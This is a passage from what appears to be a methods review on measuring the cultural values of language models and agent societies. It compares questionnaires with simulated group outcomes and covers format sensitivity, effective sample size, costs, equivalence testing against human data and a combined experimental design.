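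## Validity, sensitivity and cost compared

A questionnaire lets researchers compare a model's answers with those of thousands of people, but users rarely ask a model to rate the importance of tradition. A simulated community lets researchers observe what agents do, but usually no people have lived in the same simulated world, so there is no human result for comparison. The table applies the same criteria to all four kinds of measurement. In a group survey, researchers ask interacting agents about their values or infer the values from their messages. The entries describe typical studies of models released between 2023 and 2026, and a careful study can do better.

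| | Reference data | Construct validity | Predictive validity | Ecological validity | Sensitivity | Format dependence | Attribution of the cause | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct questioning** | Surveys from many countries | Doubtful: response bias, answers near the middle | Low for broad values, better for specific intentions | Low | Partial | High, but cheap to check | Fairly easy | Lowest |
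| **Single-model choices** | Scarce outside a few economic games | Depends on whether the options differ only in the value | Little evidence | Moderate, higher if the model does the task | Clear for named values, uncertain for nationalities | High | Fairly easy | Low |
| **Group surveys** | Good before discussion, scarce after it | Doubtful: adds the errors of whoever infers the values | Little evidence | Moderate | Low if agents don't express their personas | High; topic matters too | Hard | Medium |
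| **Group outcomes** | A few games in a few places | Weak without a theory | Unknown | High only in a close copy of real use | From none to very large | Sometimes larger than for one agent | Hardest | Highest |

### The argument for measuring outcomes

The case for outcome measures has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems affect people through what they do.
2. A model's statements about its values are a poor guide to what it does.
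3. Researchers who want to know how a system will affect people should therefore measure outcomes.

The first premise is most convincing for systems that act without talking to the people they affect. Zeng and colleagues give the example of agents that manage city traffic and put efficiency ahead of fairness, which could deepen inequality. Residents of a neglected district would wait in the same traffic however the agents answered a questionnaire. A chatbot acts by giving advice, so what it says is harder to separate from what it does. People also care about how decisions are made. Two councils might adopt identical budgets when only one had consulted the village elders, and a record of the final shares would miss that difference, which matters a great deal to the village.

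The evidence for the second premise is good for broad values and weaker for specific intentions. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about their intentions for a particular task, in the same conversation as the task, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions usually do. This result supports asking more specific questions as well as measuring outcomes.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that test outcomes predict the effects of real use better than statements do. A simulated environment may predict those effects no better than a questionnaire does. In CIVA, the simulated town in *Human Values Matter* (2026), residents can kill a neighbour and take the cash. A system that draws up a clinic's holiday rota has no comparable option, so it is unclear why the town's death rate would predict how that system assigns holidays.

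Researchers could test the assumption by scoring a set of deployed systems with both a questionnaire and a simulation, then checking which score better predicts each system's behaviour in use. They would need many systems, because with 20, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72. Until someone runs this test, the argument supports measuring outcomes in the system people will use, or in a copy with the same tools, rules and requests, much more than it supports measuring them in invented towns.

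### Format changes in groups

Outcome measures also depend on format, and interaction can increase the effect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, both with the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph, but 23 per cent when it was a descriptive bulleted list intended to mean the same.

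The same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average when it played against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the increase is expected because both players received the new format in the two-agent games, while only one did in the games against fixed strategies. But all agents in a group experiment normally receive the same format, so the larger figure is the relevant one for people designing one.

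Most format changes have far less effect. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 open-weight models through five social games and distinguished changes in presentation from changes in content. Presentation significantly affected the result in 8 of 71 comparisons. Content changes, such as adding a self-interested persona or a moral framing, did so in 56 of 111. The repeated games had only ten runs for each altered version, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

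The exceptions were severe, however. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. Presenting the persona as a table stopped Phi-3 agents from forming any shared convention. A researcher could not have predicted these effects from the changes themselves, so the only safeguard is to try several formats with the model being studied.

### Counting runs instead of agents

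Group experiments produce a lot of data from few independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets. If they all come from one run, the researcher has one experimental unit observed a million times. Treating the packets as independent observations is called pseudoreplication.

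Agents in the same run share a history, so their results tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are, as the share of the total variance that lies between runs. With equal-sized groups:

effective sample size = (runs × agents per run) / (1 + (agents per run − 1) × ρ)

Twenty runs of 25 agents give 500 scores. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, and the effective sample size is about 61. Increasing the group to 100 agents per run raises it only to 65, and with 20 runs it can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Doubling the number of runs to 40, with 25 agents each, doubles it to 122.

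The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and researchers need to estimate ρ for their own experiment from a pilot study. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested how interaction affects agents that start identical except for a private brief. Eight copies of a Qwen3 model discussed a public budget in pairs for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait, on a five-point scale, than those of agents with the same briefs but no discussion.

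Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as a single replicate. This is sound advice, but the size of the shift does not establish it, because agents that used the same number of model calls to write to themselves showed about three-quarters of the shift while remaining independent of one another. The conclusion depends on whether agents from the same run end up more alike than agents from different runs, which ρ would measure directly.

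For an outcome that belongs to the whole group, such as whether a town survives, each run provides exactly one observation. The usual approximation for comparing two conditions is:

runs per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations between runs. The constants correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 63 runs per condition, or 64 after a small correction for estimating the standard deviation. An outcome with two possible values can need more. For example, it takes about 93 runs per condition to distinguish a survival rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

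Fewer runs are needed if every agent has its own score, as with wealth or donations. At ρ = 0.3, a run of 25 agents gives about as much information as three independent agents, so about 21 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in agents' scores.

Very small experiments can't produce a significant result, however large the effect is. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every result in one condition is higher than every result in the other, an exact two-sided test gives *p* = 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition, the smallest possible *p* is 0.03.

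### What the runs cost

A CIVA run costs about $12, so 64 runs in each of two conditions cost roughly $1,500. A thorough questionnaire for two personas might have 100 questions, each asked in two orders with 100 sampled answers per order, for a total of 40,000 short calls to the model. If a call uses 150 tokens and a million tokens cost $2, the whole questionnaire costs $12, about the same as one CIVA run.

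Human data can cost much more than model calls. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card by using small models. The World Values Survey already exists, but human data for a 25-agent town would require 64 groups of 25 people, or 1,600 participants, in each country. At $10 each, that is $16,000 per country. Groups of five would need only 320 people per country, which is a good reason to keep the simulated group small.

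### Comparing simulations with people

A simulation that does not differ significantly from human data may still be a poor match, because a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 periods of activity on Voat, a real forum. The simulation averaged 37.3 active users a day and Voat 32.7. The confidence intervals overlapped, but the study had only a 47 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at its 1 per cent significance level.

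An equivalence test avoids this mistake because it requires the researcher to demonstrate the match. The researcher first decides how large a difference is acceptable, and the simulation passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A study with too few runs fails because its interval is too wide.

Bin Tareaf applied such tests to the public goods game and three bargaining games, setting the margins before the first run. In the public goods game, people contribute about half their money in the first round, and eight of 11 models came within ten percentage points of that. By the tenth round, people's contributions have fallen to about 15 per cent. No model matched this, and only one showed a clear decline. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced the downward trend, with its contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent.

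These tests compare averages, so some models passed without any human-like variation. Qwen3-14B, for example, contributed exactly half in the first round of every run. The human figures come mostly from pooled studies rather than particular countries, so even a perfect match would not show alignment with a country such as Japan. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models of 2026 may do better.

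Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open-weight models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the average human level of cooperation. It also reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later plateau. Because they chose this model for its fit, the match in level is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen beforehand.

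The simulation matched individual behaviour less well. On a regular grid of 625 players, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17 among people and 0.07 among agents. The agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average. If each made about 50 choices, identical agents cooperating at random at that rate would have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the simulated agents differed little beyond chance. They also responded to their neighbours' earlier choices differently from people. A cultural simulation could similarly get a country's average right for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the rules change.

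*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes testing agents only on human findings that have held up in follow-up research, because failing to reproduce a false finding is not a flaw in a simulation.

Researchers can also use human data to correct a simulation rather than to approve it. The statistical calibration that Hullman and colleagues describe starts with a human sample and has the model predict both those people's answers and a much larger set. In its simplest form:

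corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the sampled people − model's average for the larger set)

The weight λ depends on how informative the predictions are. Suppose 200 Ghanaians give an average answer of 0.50, while the model's predictions average 0.60 for them and 0.64 for 10,000 other Ghanaians. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 0.50 − (0.60 − 0.64), or 0.54. The model's tendency to overshoot by 0.10 cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between its predictions for the two groups.

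Hullman and colleagues report modest gains so far. In one study, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between predictions and decisions. Calibration is safer than replacing people with a model, but it still requires a human sample, and measuring a group outcome would require a sample of human groups.

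### Varied negotiations with the same ending

Realistic variety in agents' behaviour can hide an outcome that almost never varies. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided any unresolved issues. He tested four model families, with and without the providers' reasoning modes. When the agents kept no structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

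The most misleading case was DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, in a scenario about emergency power cuts. Its agents made varied moves and softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs, and no two runs followed the same path. Yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. A researcher who checked only whether the negotiations looked lively would have approved the simulation.

Under the same rules, simple scripted agents that conceded more as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs, although holding out could be sensible when an authority will settle everything anyway. The language models also agreed in 141 of 180 runs when they wrote short notes about concessions and open issues. With Gemini, nearly all of those runs ended in compromise, which is implausibly high because real negotiations of this kind reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases.

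Andric calls his check a screen because it can reject an implausible simulation but cannot validate one without matching human data. The screen is also useful for cultural experiments. If agents with Danish and Malaysian personas both fail to agree in every run, the experiment can't detect any effect of culture on agreement, however different their values are. Researchers would discover this in a pilot with neutral personas before paying for the main experiment. Ideally, the pilot outcome would fall near the middle of its range, so that cultural personas could raise or lower it.

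### Meaning in particular interactions

Orlowski and colleagues have a more basic objection to all of these scores. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement but only the wink communicates something. Words can be similarly ambiguous. "I'll think about it" may be a polite refusal in one office and a sincere promise in another, and a scoring program that compares only the words would treat the two replies as identical.

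Orlowski and colleagues argue that a culturally aligned reply requires a model that represents the relevant context well enough, can express layered meanings, and responds to the cultural cues and intentions in the user's prompt. Since those cues change from one conversation to the next, the researchers conclude that alignment is meaningful only for individual interactions, and that it is users who give a reply its cultural meaning. They recommend feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic study of how people use AI systems.

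This is a strong objection to giving a model one permanent score for "Japanese culture", but it doesn't rule out statistics. A health service could draw 300 conversations at random, have members of the community interpret each one in context, and report the share they found appropriate. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error would be at most about six percentage points. This would give a standardised score, based on interpretations, for that service and its patients.

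Scores can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. For example, a model might be twice as likely to advise daughters as sons to look after ageing parents. Each reply may seem reasonable to the person who receives it, and the difference shows up only in a count over many comparable conversations.

Better scoring can also answer part of the objection. Johnson's World Values Benchmark asks a model each survey question in several paraphrases, averages the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and corrects for the model's bias towards particular answer labels. It then compares the whole distribution with those from different countries. The paraphrases make the result less dependent on one wording, and comparing whole distributions keeps minority answers. Johnson argues that evaluations help to shape what a model appears to be, so she does not regard the result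 as neutral.

A fixed test covers only the meanings its designers thought of. Interviews with users could uncover others, for example that a form of address sounds respectful to older people but mocking to younger ones. Researchers could interview users first, use their answers to write the test, and then show users the replies that scored best and worst.

### A combined design

The four methods have different enough strengths that one experiment can use several of them. In the earlier example, a director and four department heads divide a budget of 100 units. The hypothesis is that the department heads accept a larger share for the director when the agents have personas from Malaysia, which scores high on power distance, than when they have personas from Denmark, which scores low.

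1. **Fix the analysis.** Before the first run, the researchers publish the hypothesis, the main outcome (the director's share), the number of runs, the rule for excluding agents and the margin that will count as a match with people. Bin Tareaf deposited his plan publicly about three hours before his first recorded run.
2. **Question the agents.** In separate conversations, each agent answers specific questions about deference to a superior, with the options in both orders.
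3. **Verify the personas.** The agents hold short discussions about authority at work, and raters who don't know the assigned personas judge which values the agents express. The researchers replace agents that fail with others that have the same assigned values.
4. **Run the process.** Each group divides the budget under fixed rules, in at least 64 runs per country.
5. **Repeat it with controls.** Some groups have neutral personas, some receive their personas in another format, and in some nobody has the title of director.
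6. **Compare the agents with human groups.** Groups of five people in each country divide a budget under the same rules, and an equivalence test compares their results with the agents'.

The neutral groups provide a baseline for showing whether the Malaysian personas, the Danish personas or both changed the model's behaviour. Removing the title tests the proposed mechanism, deference to a superior.

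The format control takes many runs because it has to test whether the cultural difference changes with the format. A new format may raise the director's share equally in both countries, which leaves the difference intact. Detecting a change of half a standard deviation in the difference takes about 126 runs in each of four conditions, or 504 in total. Researchers who can't do that many can at least report the cultural difference separately for each format.

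The earlier steps help explain a null result. If the agents state and express different attitudes to authority but divide the budget in the same way, the rules may prevent those attitudes from affecting the division.

How many robustness checks a study needs depends on its claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye's team, calls for modest checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the strongest when it informs policy. Robustness alone can't establish cultural alignment, however, because even an effect that survives every change of format must be compared with human data before researchers can call it Malaysian or Danish.

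### Which method for which purpose

Questionnaires and single-model choices are the practical way to compare models, because every model can answer the same items for the same countries at low cost. Researchers should ask specific questions in several formats, compare whole distributions of answers, and check whether the answers change in the right direction from one country to another. The resulting ranking applies only to the questions asked, and each new version of a model needs to be tested again.

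An audit of a deployed system should begin with what that system does. For a chatbot, auditors can sample real or realistic conversations and have members of the affected communities judge the replies. For a group of agents that allocates housing or schedules staff, they can run the system with its real tools and rules, changing only the applicants' cultural background or the language of the request. Questionnaires can suggest where to look, but auditors should still treat a bad allocation as a failure even if the system scored well on a questionnaire.

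Simulating a population is the most demanding use, because the simulation has to reproduce differences between people as well as their average. Researchers can estimate opinion by building personas from real respondents and calibrating the results with a fresh human sample. To predict what a group will do, they need data from human groups in a closely related situation, including how individuals respond to one another. Without such data, they can use a simulated Malaysian committee to generate hypotheses to test in Malaysia, but not to forecast what a real committee would decide.
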